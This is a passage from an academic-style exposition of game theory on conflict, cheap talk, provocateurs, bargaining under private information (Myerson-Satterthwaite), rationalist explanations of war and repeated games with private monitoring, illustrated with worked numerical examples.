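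Leaders go through these eighteen steps in their heads before anyone acts, but the experiments described earlier suggest that people reason only a step or two ahead. Leaders who began by expecting only opportunists to attack, and stopped after three steps, would attack less than 4% of the time. If they began by thinking that the other side was as likely to attack as not, everyone with a cost below about 0.6 would attack straight away, and three more steps would lead the rest to attack too. How quickly real parties reach the bad outcome therefore depends on how suspicious they are at the start.

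### What the contagion needs

Opportunists start the contagion, but it spreads only if there are enough leaders at every level of reluctance above them. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) show in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that the fear reaches everyone, however small m is, if the share of leaders with costs below c is at least c/d for every possible c. Costs spread evenly from 0 to C meet this condition when C is less than d.

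Contagion does not spread when there is a gap between the opportunists' costs and everyone else's. Suppose 1% of leaders are opportunists, the rest all have costs above 0.4, and d is 1.2. At c = 0.4, the condition requires a third of leaders to have lower costs, but only 1% do. A leader with a cost of 0.4 has little to fear from that 1%, so the contagion stops at once. Baliga and Sjöström note that Kydd's models have no contagion because they have a few separate types instead of a continuous range. The worked example also has separate types, which is why it took so many opportunists to prevent cooperation there.

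The contagion also occurs only when each side is unsure of the other's type. Suppose one leader in a hundred is an opportunist, d = 1.2, and one leader's cost becomes public. There is a 98% chance that this cost is above 0.022, in which case there is an equilibrium where this leader holds back and the other attacks only if they are an opportunist. A party could therefore make peace much more likely by making its own type known, even if it learned nothing about the other side.

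This works only when opportunists are rare. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) point out in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* that peace requires each side to trust the other. In the worked example, a party would have defected even if everyone had known it was a conditional cooperator.

### How a tough message can help

Talk looks useless here because every leader wants the other to hold back, whatever they plan to do themselves. Aumann gave the same reason in the case of the stag hunt. The leaders cannot simply divide into an aggressive group that says "tough" and a peaceful group that says "mild". The other side would attack anyone who said "tough", so aggressive leaders would say "mild" instead. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) prove that under such a division everyone attacks, whatever the messages are.

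But leaders may also want to know what the other side will do. An opportunist has no use for this information because they will attack anyway. A very peaceful leader has little use for it because they will hold back unless an attack is almost certain. Leaders in between want this information most because they want to match what the other side does.

The two authors use this difference to build an equilibrium with informative talk. It has two cutoffs, L and H. Both leaders speak at once. Those with costs between L and H say "tough", while those below L and those above H all say "mild". What happens next depends on the pair of messages:

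- If both said "tough", both hold back. An opportunist would have said "mild", so each now knows that the other is a conditional cooperator.
- If one said "tough" and the other "mild", both attack.
- If both said "mild", leaders with costs above H hold back and those with costs below L attack.

Saying "tough" provokes most opponents, but it removes all doubt about what they will do. With C = 1, a leader with cost c who says "tough" ends up fighting everyone who said "mild" and gets −(1 − H + L)c on average. Saying "mild" and then holding back against other mild senders yields −(H − L)c − Ld. Saying "mild" and then always attacking yields −c + (1 − H)m. A leader at H must be indifferent between the first option and the second, and a leader at L between the first and the third:

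[1 − 2(H − L)]H = Ld

(H − L)L = (1 − H)m

For d = 1.2 and m = 0.01, these give L ≈ 0.153 and H ≈ 0.205. About 15% of leaders say "mild" and attack, 5% say "tough", and 80% say "mild" and hold back if the other side says "mild" too. Pairs of leaders from the last group make up 63.2% of all pairs, and pairs who both say "tough" make up another 0.3%, so about 63% of pairs are at peace, compared with none without talk.

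The average payoffs of three leaders show that none of them gains by switching:

| Leader's cost | Say "tough" | Say "mild", hold back if the other is mild | Say "mild", attack | No talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.047 | −0.186 | **−0.042** | −0.050 |
| 0.18 | **−0.171** | −0.193 | −0.172 | −0.180 |
| 0.60 | −0.569 | **−0.215** | −0.592 | −0.600 |

After two mild messages, each leader puts the chance of an attack at 16%. At that level of risk, leaders with costs up to 0.202 would attack. Those with costs between 0.153 and 0.202 would have been the next to switch to attacking out of fear, but they have all said "tough" and so are ruled out as opponents. Among the remaining leaders who plan to hold back, the lowest cost is 0.205, so none of them switches to attacking.

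Most leaders who say "mild" and then attack are conditional cooperators who do so because they fear being attacked. These conditional cooperators make up 14% of all leaders, and opportunists make up 1%.

Here the mild message comes from both ends of the range, unlike in Crawford and Sobel's model, where each message came from a single interval of states. This is possible because both parties talk and then act, so each has a reason to find out what the other will do.

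Baliga and Sjöström find all three kinds of leader in history. Britain's friendly approach to Germany in 1912, meant to prevent a naval arms race, was mild and sincere. Hitler was mild and insincere when he agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" but later concluded successful arms control agreements with it. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because historians could tell which kind each leader was only afterwards.

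### How rare opportunists must be

The equilibrium depends on opportunists being rare. With C = 1 and d = 1.2 throughout, the two equations give:

| Opportunists | L | H | Pairs at peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.062 | 0.077 | 85% |
| 1% | 0.153 | 0.205 | 63% |
| 5% | 0.210 | 0.362 | 43% |
| more than about 8.2% | no solution | no solution | 0% |

Baliga and Sjöström prove that peace becomes almost certain as opportunists become very rare. Even when only one player in a thousand is an opportunist, though, 15% of pairs still end in conflict. This kind of talk stops working abruptly when the share of opportunists rises above 8.2%. Just below that share, about 39% of pairs are at peace.

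The two sides must also agree on what the messages mean. At 1% the equations have a second solution, with cutoffs of about 0.010 and 0.498, in which nearly half the leaders call themselves tough and 49% of pairs are at peace. There is also still an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages and attacks. A leader who says "tough" to an opponent who doesn't know the convention is likely to provoke an attack, even from another tough leader. The model shows that messages alone can break the contagion, but it doesn't explain how two distrustful parties would come to use them this way.

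### The provocateur

A third party's messages can make matters worse. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) adds an extremist to country A who enjoys aggression by A but, like everyone else, wants country B to hold back. Both leaders know what the extremist wants. The extremist also knows how much A's leader would lose by being aggressive, and can only make public statements.

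In the earlier example, with C = 1, m = 0.1 and d = 0.8, a third of leaders attack without a provocateur and 44% of pairs are at peace. In the equilibrium with a provocateur, the provocateur speaks out only when the cost of A's leader is between about 0.45 and 0.66. A's leader then attacks, and so does B's leader unless their cost is above 0.8. When the provocateur stays silent, A's leader attacks if their cost is below 0.45, and B's leader attacks if their cost is below 0.50. The share of pairs at peace falls from 44% to 17%.

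B's leader listens to the provocateur, a known troublemaker, because the provocateur speaks only when A's leader is someone who will attack if they expect B to. When the provocateur speaks, B's leader therefore concludes that A's leader is such a person, and A's leader knows this. Each side then attacks because it correctly expects the other to.

Suppose A's leader has a cost of 0.5 and unilaterally ignores the provocation. B attacks with a probability of 80%, so the leader loses 0.64 on average by holding back but would lose 0.48 by attacking. Without the provocateur, the same leader would have held back and expected to lose only 0.27.

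The provocateur causes harm even when silent, because B can then infer that A's leader is not one of the hesitant ones, who could have gone either way. The leader must be either very peaceful or ready to attack without any encouragement. The provocateur stays silent with both types because speaking would make B more aggressive without changing what A does. After silence, the chance that A attacks is 57%, compared with 33% if there were no provocateur. Every type of leader on both sides is worse off than if the provocateur did not exist.

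Baliga and Sjöström argue that an agreement between the two leaders to ignore provocations may not hold, because a leader who failed to react could look weak and suffer for it. One of their examples is the December 2001 attack on the Indian parliament by militants who, they say, were sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency. India mobilised for war, and Pakistan's president moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. Because the militants used violence, the case fits the pattern of mutual escalation better than it fits the model's claim that words alone can cause it.

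A provocateur has this power only where fear of an attack makes the other side more likely to attack. In the game of chicken, a player who expects an attack does better to back down, so a hawkish extremist has no influence. A pacifist does have influence, by persuading one side to back down, although this makes the other side more aggressive. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2017) models two rivals over territory and finds that each side's fear increases the other's when fighting would do fairly little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. When fighting would be very destructive, as between nuclear powers, the situation is closer to chicken, and wars result from failed deterrence instead.

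### Build-ups and restraint

Governments also watch what their rivals do. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd 1997) showed that suspicion between rivals can grow without any psychological bias. Many scholars had blamed arms races on such bias, because each side seemed too quick to see the other's defensive weapons as a threat.

In his model, governments first decide whether to arm and then whether to go to war. Some are greedy and others only want security. Each has private but unreliable intelligence about the other, so it doesn't know what the other wants or how much the other fears it. In one equilibrium, security seekers who trust the other side refrain from arming, while those who fear it arm. Arming can then be a sign of greed or fear, but an observer who understands this should still become more suspicious of a government that arms. Suppose that 20% of governments are greedy,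 40% are fearful security seekers and 40% are trusting ones, and that the first two groups arm. When an observer sees a government arm, the chance that it is greedy rises from 20% to 33%.

Restraint reduces mistrust. Kydd finds that states are especially likely to use it to show good intentions if they are weak or would lose a lot from arms races and war. To be reassuring, a concession has to carry a moderate risk. An aggressive state would also make a concession with no military importance, so making one does not show good intentions, while a peaceful state would not risk one that is too dangerous.

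Kydd later concluded that conflicts between two security seekers probably make up a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky dispute this for parties who meet repeatedly.

### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

Acemoglu and Wolitzky separate three problems that accounts of conflict often treat as one. *Mistrust* is uncertainty about what the other side wants or can do. *Misperception* is seeing its actions imperfectly. *Misunderstanding* is uncertainty about what the other side has seen or how much it trusts you. For example, when Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, most Americans saw the trip as consistent with existing policy, while China saw it as a significant escalation. A government that does not realise how its rival saw an event like this will misread the rival's response.

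Mistrust is the only obstacle to cooperation in the conflict game, and a party can sometimes overcome it by moving first. Suppose that in the worked example one party chooses, the other observes the choice, and opportunists always defect. A conditional cooperator who moves first and cooperates expects 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2.0. Defecting yields 0, because the second party will defect in reply. The first party therefore cooperates, even though the same 20% of opportunists made cooperation impossible when both chose at once. Moving first and cooperating is worth less if the second party sometimes mistakes cooperation for defection, but the first party will still cooperate as long as this happens no more than a quarter of the time.

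Acemoglu and Wolitzky then let the parties meet repeatedly, taking turns to move first. Each party's type stays the same, and each thinks only about the current round. The second party may mistake cooperation for defection but never the reverse. The outcome for two conditional cooperators depends on who knows about the mistakes and how long they remember.

If both parties know when a mistake has occurred, they end up cooperating. A party that knows the other misread its action understands why the other then defects, and keeps cooperating until the other reads an action correctly. From then on, they trust each other.

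If only the party that made the mistake observes the signal, a single error can lead both parties to keep defecting. Suppose that mistakes happen 5% of the time and the payoffs are those of the worked example. A party will then cooperate as first mover only if it puts the chance that the other is an opportunist below 37%. A cooperates in the first round, but B mistakenly sees a defection. B's estimate that A is an opportunist rises from 20% to 83%, so B defects in the next round. A does not know about the mistake and considers that one of them may have misread the other, but because such mistakes are rare, its estimate that B is an opportunist rises to 72%, and it defects too. From then on, each expects the other to defect and sees no evidence to the contrary. Mistakes in the first round alone lead 5% of pairs to this outcome.

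A short memory lets the parties escape conflict for a while. Suppose each party remembers only the other's latest opening move, as a new generation might know that two groups are in conflict but not how it started. After many rounds, a mistake would probably have started a conflict even between well-meaning groups, so being in conflict is only weak evidence that the other side is an opportunist. One side eventually tries cooperating again, and peace lasts until the next mistake. With the same payoffs, this fresh start comes every 11 rounds, and the parties are in conflict in about 26% of rounds.

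Making mistakes rarer hardly reduces the time spent in conflict. If mistakes happen 1% of the time instead of 5%, conflicts start less often, but each one is stronger evidence of bad intentions. The fresh start then comes only every 49 rounds, and the parties still spend 21% of rounds in conflict. As mistakes become even rarer, the share of rounds spent in conflict approaches 20%, not zero. The disagreement with Kydd rests on this result, since Kydd's prediction holds when the parties meet only once.

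These results depend heavily on the assumption that parties think only about the current round. A party that cared about the future might risk one more cooperative move to find out whether the other side was as hostile as it seemed, so permanent traps would be harder to sustain.

Some evidence suggests that one side becomes more distrustful and hostile when it overhears messages the other did not mean for it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite work by DellaVigna and colleagues on Croatian villages that could pick up Serbian radio, which broadcast nationalist material for a Serbian audience. These villages voted more for extreme Croatian nationalist parties and had more anti-Serbian graffiti. The finding does not show whether conflicts then follow the cycles that the model predicts.

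### Lasting peace and lasting conflict

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model builds on the version with short memories. Each group consists entirely of conditional cooperators or entirely of opportunists. An older member of one group meets a younger member of the other and can give up some payoff to send a private reassurance. Opportunists sometimes send it too, so it is only just persuasive.

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov then add a chance that the message leaks, in which case everyone also learns what the two parties did next. They show that two equilibria can exist under the same conditions, however small this chance is. In one, peace becomes permanent after the first leaked message that leads to mutual cooperation, and in the other, conflict becomes permanent after the first leaked message that ends in conflict.

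Opportunists never cooperate, so a public success proves that both groups are conditional cooperators and gives later generations good reason to trust each other. A public failure is weaker evidence, because it can happen even when neither group is opportunist. Conflict then lasts only because everyone treats the failure as final and expects everyone else to do the same.

The paper also claims that leaks make individual conflicts last longer, but this argument is weaker. It relies on cases in which the receiver sometimes cooperates even though every sender attacks after sending a reassurance. A receiver who understood the senders' behaviour would always defect.

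Gyarmathy and Lukyanov recommend public pledges when the audience will reliably treat one visible success as a fresh start, and private channels when it won't. The case for starting in private is stronger for parties with a long history of failed public talks, because they have the most to lose from another public failure.

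## Misstating what one stands to gain or lose

Leaders in the conflict game attacked because they feared an attack. Two parties can also lose a joint gain without fear or ill will, because each wants a better share and is the only one who knows what the deal is worth to it. *The Sealed-Bid Mechanism for Bargaining with Incomplete Information* gives the example of two divisions of one firm setting an internal price for something one supplies to the other. The supplier knows its costs and the customer knows its benefits, and each has a reason to misstate them.

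### Splitting the difference

Suppose an object is worth v to the buyer and would cost the seller c to give up. Each party knows its own number, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analysed a simple rule in which both parties submit sealed reports of their numbers. If the buyer's reported value is at least the seller's reported cost, they trade at the price halfway between the two reports. Otherwise they don't trade.

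If both told the truth, they would trade whenever v exceeds c, which happens half the time. The average gain over all pairs would be 1/6, and each party would get 1/12.

But a buyer who expects the truth from the seller does better by understating its value. If it reports r, it trades with every seller whose cost is below r and pays (r + c)/2. Its average payoff is vr − r²/2 − r²/4, or vr − ¾r², which is highest at r = 2v/3. A buyer with a value of 0.9 therefore reports 0.6. It loses the trades with sellers whose costs lie between 0.6 and 0.9, which were worth less to it, but pays 0.15 less in each remaining trade. Its average payoff rises from 0.2025 to 0.27.

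A seller who expects this will overstate its cost, and in equilibrium each side's misreport must be the best response to the other's. In the equilibrium with linear strategies, the buyer reports 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller reports 2c/3 + 1/4, so the seller's reports are evenly spread from 1/4 to 11/12. If the buyer raises its report r slightly, it gains v − r from each seller it newly reaches, but pays half of the increase to every seller it would have traded with anyway. These effects balance when v − r = (r − 1/4)/2, which gives r = 2v/3 + 1/12. The same reasoning for the seller gives 2c/3 + 1/4.

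The buyer's report is at least as high as the seller's only when v exceeds c by 1/4 or more.

| | Pairs that trade | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both truthful | 50% | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Only the buyer misreports | 33% | 0.111 | 0.037 | 0.148 |
| Both misreport, in equilibrium | 28% | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.141 |

The total expected gain in equilibrium is 9/64 instead of 1/6, a loss of about 16%. The parties are in much the same position as in a prisoner's dilemma. For example, a buyer with a value of 0.6 and a seller with a cost of 0.4 report about 0.48 and 0.52, so they don't trade and lose a joint gain of 0.2. Of the pairs that could gain from trading, 44% fail to trade, but these are the pairs with the least to gain.

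This is also a favourable case. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes infinitely many other equilibria of the same game, some of which yield no gains. For instance, if every buyer reports 0 and every seller reports 1, nobody trades and nobody can gain by changing their own report. Laboratory subjects in the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* did much better, capturing a large part of the available gains and behaving roughly as the linear equilibrium predicts.

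### Honesty through a mediator

A different procedure, such as making offers in turn or bargaining for several days, might lose less. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, cover every possible procedure with the *revelation principle*. According to this principle, the parties could achieve any equilibrium outcome of any bargaining procedure by reporting truthfully to a mediator who follows suitable rules.

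A mediator who asks both parties for their valuations in confidence can reproduce any equilibrium of any procedure. The mediator works out what each party would have done in that equilibrium, given the valuation it reports, and carries out the result. If a party could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained in the original procedure by acting as if it had a different valuation, so the procedure would not have been in equilibrium. The mediator's rules are therefore *incentive compatible*, meaning that reporting truthfully is each party's best choice when the other does so.

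In the example, the mediator would let the parties trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4, at a price of (v + c + 1/2)/3. Both would then report truthfully, because the rules already include the distortion they would otherwise add themselves, but they would still lose the same 16%.

According to Ohio State University lecture notes on Myerson and Satterthwaite's paper, the principle assumes that the mediator can commit to following the rules even after learning both valuations. When the value is 0.6 and the cost is 0.4, the mediator knows that the parties could gain 0.2 but still has to forbid the trade. If the parties expected the mediator to allow such trades, they would go back to misreporting.

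### Why some gains must be lost

In the uniform example, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no procedure with voluntary participation has an equilibrium that does better than 9/64. Their general theorem has these conditions:

- One seller owns a single indivisible object, and there is one possible buyer.
- Each party knows its own valuation, and the two valuations are statistically independent, so neither provides any information about the other.
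- Each valuation has a continuous, positive probability density over a whole interval, and the two intervals overlap, so either party might turn out to value the object more.
- Both parties are risk-neutral, and their preferences are *quasi-linear*. The object is worth a fixed sum of money to each of them, however rich they are.
- Participation is voluntary. Each party, knowing its own valuation but not the other's, must expect to do at least as well as it would without trading.
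- Nobody else puts money in, so the seller receives only what the buyer pays.

Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the object always ends up with the party that values it more.

The proof compares the payoffs needed to keep both parties honest with the gains from trade. If a mediator lets the parties trade whenever v exceeds c, a buyer with value v in the uniform example trades with probability v. This buyer could imitate one with a slightly lower value, and would gain more than that buyer by the difference in value each time it got the object. To keep it honest, the rules must make its payoff rise with its value at a rate equal to its chance of trading. A buyer with a value of 0 can stay away, so it must get at least 0. Adding up the increases from there shows that a buyer with value v must get at least v²/2. Similarly, a seller with cost c must get at least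 (1 − c)²/2. Each of these averages 1/6, so the parties must get at least 1/3 in total on average, but trade creates only 1/6.

Suppose the buyer pays the seller's reported cost and the seller receives the buyer's reported value. Neither party's report affects its own price, so neither has a reason to lie. If the value is 0.6 and the cost is 0.4, the buyer pays 0.4 and the seller receives 0.6, so somebody else has to supply the missing 0.2. The shortfall arises because each party receives the full gain of 0.2, while the trade creates only 0.2 in total.

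The condition about densities matters. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that if the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 works perfectly, because both parties agree to it exactly when trade is worthwhile. Neither party can have a valuation near the price, where trades with small gains would be lost. If every cost from 1 to 4 and every value from 0 to 3 becomes even slightly possible, some loss is unavoidable, but it can be small.

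How much the parties lose depends on the distributions of costs and values. In the uniform example, a fixed price of 1/2 that each side can accept or refuse yields 1/8, or three quarters of the possible gains, and gives nobody a reason to misreport. McAfee (2007) proves in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that a suitable fixed price loses at most half of the gains whenever the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* estimates that 17–24% of pairs negotiating over used cars at wholesale auctions fail to make a trade that would benefit both, which wastes 12–23% of the available gains. These estimates suggest that the limits identified by Myerson and Satterthwaite explain only part of the loss in actual bargaining.

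### Ways around the theorem

Every way to avoid this result drops one of its conditions. The simplest is to have an outsider pay the difference. But in the uniform example, the smallest subsidy that makes fully efficient trade possible averages 1/6 per pair, which equals the average gain from that trade. An outsider who controls the trade for profit makes matters worse. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that a profit-maximising broker would allow trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/2. The total gain then falls to 1/12, and the broker keeps half of it.

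The parties could also sign an agreement before they know their own stakes. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet designed a scheme for this, the *expected-externality mechanism*, in which each party pays for the average effect of its report on the other. In the uniform example, the object changes hands whenever the reported value exceeds the reported cost, and the buyer pays the seller 1/4 + (v² − c²)/2 whether they trade or not. If this amount is negative, the seller pays the buyer. A buyer who reports v gets the object from every seller whose cost is below v, which costs sellers v²/2 on average. The report adds exactly that amount to the buyer's payment, so the buyer wants to trade only when trade is worthwhile. The same is true of the seller.

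This mechanism captures the full 1/6 without a subsidy, but some parties expect to lose from it. A buyer with value v expects v²/2 − 1/12, which is negative if v is below about 0.41. Such a buyer would refuse to take part if it already knew its value, and so would a seller with a cost above about 0.59. If both sign before learning their own value or cost, each expects 1/12, which is more than the 0.070 each expects from splitting the difference. A head office can hold two divisions to such an agreement after they learn their values and costs. Two governments usually know their stakes before they start negotiating, and they have no higher authority to enforce an agreement.

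Even voluntary participation gives parties less freedom than many bargainers have, because they can refuse to take part but cannot walk away once they hear the price. Shimer and Werning (2015), in *Efficiency and Information Transmission in Bilateral Trading*, study parties who can do both. Hearing the price does no harm when each party's valuation depends only on its own information. But if the seller knows something that affects what the object is worth to the buyer, the buyer takes a low price as a sign that the object may be worth less. Trade can then break down unless the buyer cannot infer everything the seller knows from the price.

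*Shared ownership* removes the incentive to misreport in one direction. Suppose each party starts with half of the object and values the whole at a number equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The Ohio State lecture notes work through a rule in which whoever reports the higher value buys the other's half for a third of that report. Someone who was sure to sell would overstate their value, and someone who was sure to buy would understate it. These two temptations cancel because neither party knows whether it will buy or sell. A party with value v gets v²/2 + 1/6 on average by telling the truth, at least 1/24 more than by keeping its half.

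This contradicts the usual reading of the Coase theorem, which holds that who owns what at the start doesn't affect whether bargainers reach an efficient outcome. Splitting ownership is not always better, though. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026), two parties negotiate over two different assets. If each owns one, fully efficient trade is possible when the assets are worth more together than apart, since each party may be eager to complete the pair, but impossible when they are worth less together. If one party owns both, the results are reversed. Some of the results depend heavily on the assumption that an owner can be worse off with both assets than with one, as with patents that carry maintenance fees.

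When there are many traders on both sides, a single report rarely affects the price much, so a trader who misreports gains little and may lose the trade. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, cite several proofs that trade becomes almost fully efficient as the number of traders grows. However, the traders have to be offering much the same thing, and a government in a dispute with its neighbour can't settle it with anyone else.

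Garratt and Pycia drop the assumption of quasi-linear preferences and assume instead that people will pay more for the object when they are richer, which also means that money is worth more to whoever has the object. In one of their examples, a person with money m has utility m without the object and (1 + θ)m with it, where θ is the private valuation. A lottery then gives one party the object and all the money, and each party's chance of winning is proportional to what that party had at the start.

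If the seller has 40, the buyer has 60, and θ is 0.5 for both, the seller's utility before the lottery is 60. The lottery gives the seller a 40% chance of 150, which is also worth 60. The buyer's utility rises from 60 to 90, the value of a 60% chance of 150. Neither has any reason to lie because the lottery doesn't depend on their reports. The example assumes people who don't mind staking everything they own. The general result allows for people who do mind, but it is least useful when the parties know very little about each other, because it requires either that private information affects their preferences only slightly or that their uncertainty about each other stays within a narrow range.

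Finally, the theorem assumes independent valuations. If the valuations are related, a mediator can use one party's report to test the other's, as the next section explains.

### Shared projects

Having many participants helps in a market because a buyer who understates what an object is worth to it risks losing the object. In a shared project, such as a flood barrier, a member who understates its benefit still enjoys the project if the others pay for it. Each member's report determines its own bill, so each understates. Members had the opposite incentive in the common-value experiments described earlier, where they sent good news to raise other people's contributions.

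Suppose each member's benefit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the project costs 0.4 per member, and the group wants to build it whenever total benefits exceed total costs. The reasoning behind Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem also gives the most that honest, willing members can contribute:

| Members | Greatest share of the cost they can cover |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 55% |
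| 3 | 40% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 100 | under 0.1% |

With 100 members, the project is almost always worth building, since their total benefit averages about 50 and the project costs 40. But because the group would build it almost regardless of what any one member reports, a member with a benefit of 0.9 could report 0 and still get the project. That member will report honestly only if the group charges it hardly more than a member whose benefit is 0, who will pay nothing. With two members, each member's report often affects whether they build, so understating is riskier.

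*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) reaches a more hopeful result for groups that bargain over the size of a project and who pays for it. Every member misstates its preferences, but in some equilibria the distortions offset each other and the outcome is efficient. This requires each member to respond correctly to what the others will declare, which is harder when members don't know each other's true preferences. The paper also assumes that members prefer having some of the project and some money left over to lacking either one. Without this assumption, the result can fail even with two members.

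### War as failed bargaining

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) applies similar reasoning to governments. War is costly, so two governments that could foresee its result would both do better to agree to that result without fighting. In Fearon's example, two sides dispute $100. Either can fight, at a cost of $20 to each, for an even chance of winning everything. Fighting is worth $30 to each side on average, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69. A convincing explanation of war must therefore show why governments fail to reach such a settlement.

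If both sides were sure of winning, each would expect $80 from fighting and no split would satisfy both. But optimism alone doesn't explain why they fight, because two rational governments with the same information should agree about the odds. If they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't, and both could gain by sharing what they know. Fearon argues that each also has a reason to misreport it, because a government that seems stronger or more willing to fight can get a better deal.

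A variation on his example shows how this leads to war. Side A makes a single demand, which side B must accept or fight. A's cost of fighting is still $20, but B's is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40, and only B knows it. If A demands $50, B always accepts. If A demands $60, B fights when its cost is below $10, which happens a quarter of the time. A then gets 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 30 = $52.50 on average, more than any other demand would bring. A therefore does best by demanding $60, even though this creates a 25% risk of a war that neither side wants.

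If B announced its costs, the announcement would be cheap talk, like the promise in the worked example, and A would still demand $60. A learns more from costly signals, such as mobilising troops. But a signal may have to create a real risk of war to distinguish a determined government from a bluffing one, so signalling can make war more likely. The two sides might also agree that each will disclose evidence only if the other does, a remedy discussed later with audits and hard evidence.

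Fearon sees this pattern in July 1914. On the 21st, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning because Russia would have said much the same if it were bluffing. Germany's secretary of state had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor hid how strongly Germany backed Austria so that Germany would not look like the aggressor. For the same reason, he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and Britain's foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until the 29th.

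Governments also hide their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about its own recently reformed army. Japan might have won concessions by convincing Russia that the odds were closer than Russia believed, but a government that reveals its plans and capabilities can lose part of the advantage they give it.

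*War Is in the Error Term* argues that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the variation above, A makes the same demand every time, and whether war follows depends on a cost that A could not have known.

### When both sides know the stakes

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, raises the more serious objection that private information explains some wars poorly. One difficulty is their length. Fighting reveals what each side can do and how much it is willing to bear, so uncertainty should shrink after a few years. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and 39 lasted at least ten. Powell takes these figures from later work by Fearon, who had himself concluded that private information may explain the early stages of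 such wars but not their length.

The other difficulty is that better information sometimes leads to war. In the standard bargaining models, a government that knows exactly what its rival would accept always prefers to concede it. But Britain made repeated concessions to Hitler while it was unsure of his aims, and went to war as it became more confident that he wanted more than it was willing to give.

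Powell argues that *commitment problems* fit such cases better. These arise when an agreement would benefit both sides but one of them will have a reason to break it later. Suppose two sides divide $100 this year and another $100 next year. Either can start a fight, which costs each side $20, and the winner takes all the money not yet divided. Side A would win 90% of the time this year but only 10% next year, and both sides know this.

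Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 200 − 20 = $160 to A. B could match that only by offering A all of this year's $100 and promising at least $60 of next year's. But next year B would expect 0.9 × 100 − 20 = $70 from fighting, so it would leave A no more than $30. A therefore attacks this year, although both sides would prefer a peace that gave A $170 and B $30. No report about costs or strength would help, because B isn't hiding anything and may even intend to keep its promise when it makes it.

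Powell doesn't count how many wars each account explains, and he accepts that private information is important in many wars, including the early stages of the conflict with Hitler. Private information and commitment problems can also occur together. But where the problem is commitment, the remedy is to enforce the promise or slow the shift in power. If A's chance of winning fell from 75% to 25% instead, fighting now would be worth $130 to A, and B could credibly offer up to $145 over the two years.

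## Comparing reports with one another

In Powell's model, the two sides fight because nothing can make the stronger one keep its promise the following year. Partners who expect to keep dealing with each other can enforce such promises themselves, since a partner who breaks a promise loses the other's future cooperation. Without a known last round, neither partner has a final, most valuable lie to save its credibility for, as the enemy in Sobel's model does. But partners can punish only the cheating they detect. Under *hidden conduct*, they observe each other's past actions only through noisy private signals, so a bad result may mean cheating or bad luck.

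The standard case is George Stigler's 1964 model of secret price cuts. Several firms agree to keep prices high, but each negotiates privately with its buyers and sees only its own sales. When a firm's sales fall, a rival may have undercut it, or buyers may have needed less. If the firm never retaliates, it encourages rivals to cheat, but if it retaliates after every bad month, it starts price wars even when no one has cheated. *Collusion with secret price cuts* reports experiments in which players colluded less when they had imperfect information. They did not use the strategies that theory recommends, which respond to bad results with temporary or permanent punishment, and seemed to settle on the ordinary competitive outcome.

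Each firm holds part of the evidence, so pooling it might help. Compte (1998) and Kandori and Matsushima (1998) studied partners who can use cheap talk to tell each other what they have observed. *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) summarises the result that sufficiently patient partners can get arbitrarily close to any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. The proofs need at least three partners, so that two can report on the third without their own payoffs depending on what they report.

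Neither paper showed that the partners needed to talk. Sugaya proved in 2015 that, under very general conditions, sufficiently patient partners can do as well without talking. Awaya and Krishna therefore asked what reports add when the partners' patience is limited.

### Two answers that should match

In one of their examples, two partners each investigate the same question every month. The question could be whether demand will rise or fall, with both equally likely. To cooperate is to do the work, and to defect is to skip it. The average payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma:

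| Own choice | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Suppose that a partner who works gets the right answer 99% of the time, while one who doesn't can only guess. Neither sees the other's work or answer, or observes its own payoffs or the truth as they go along. Each values next month's payoffs at 90% of this month's.

Without reports, the two partners cannot cooperate. Each partner's own answer is "rise" half the time and "fall" half the time, whatever the other does, so neither can tell whether the other did the work. Skipping it therefore has no consequences, and both skip it every month.

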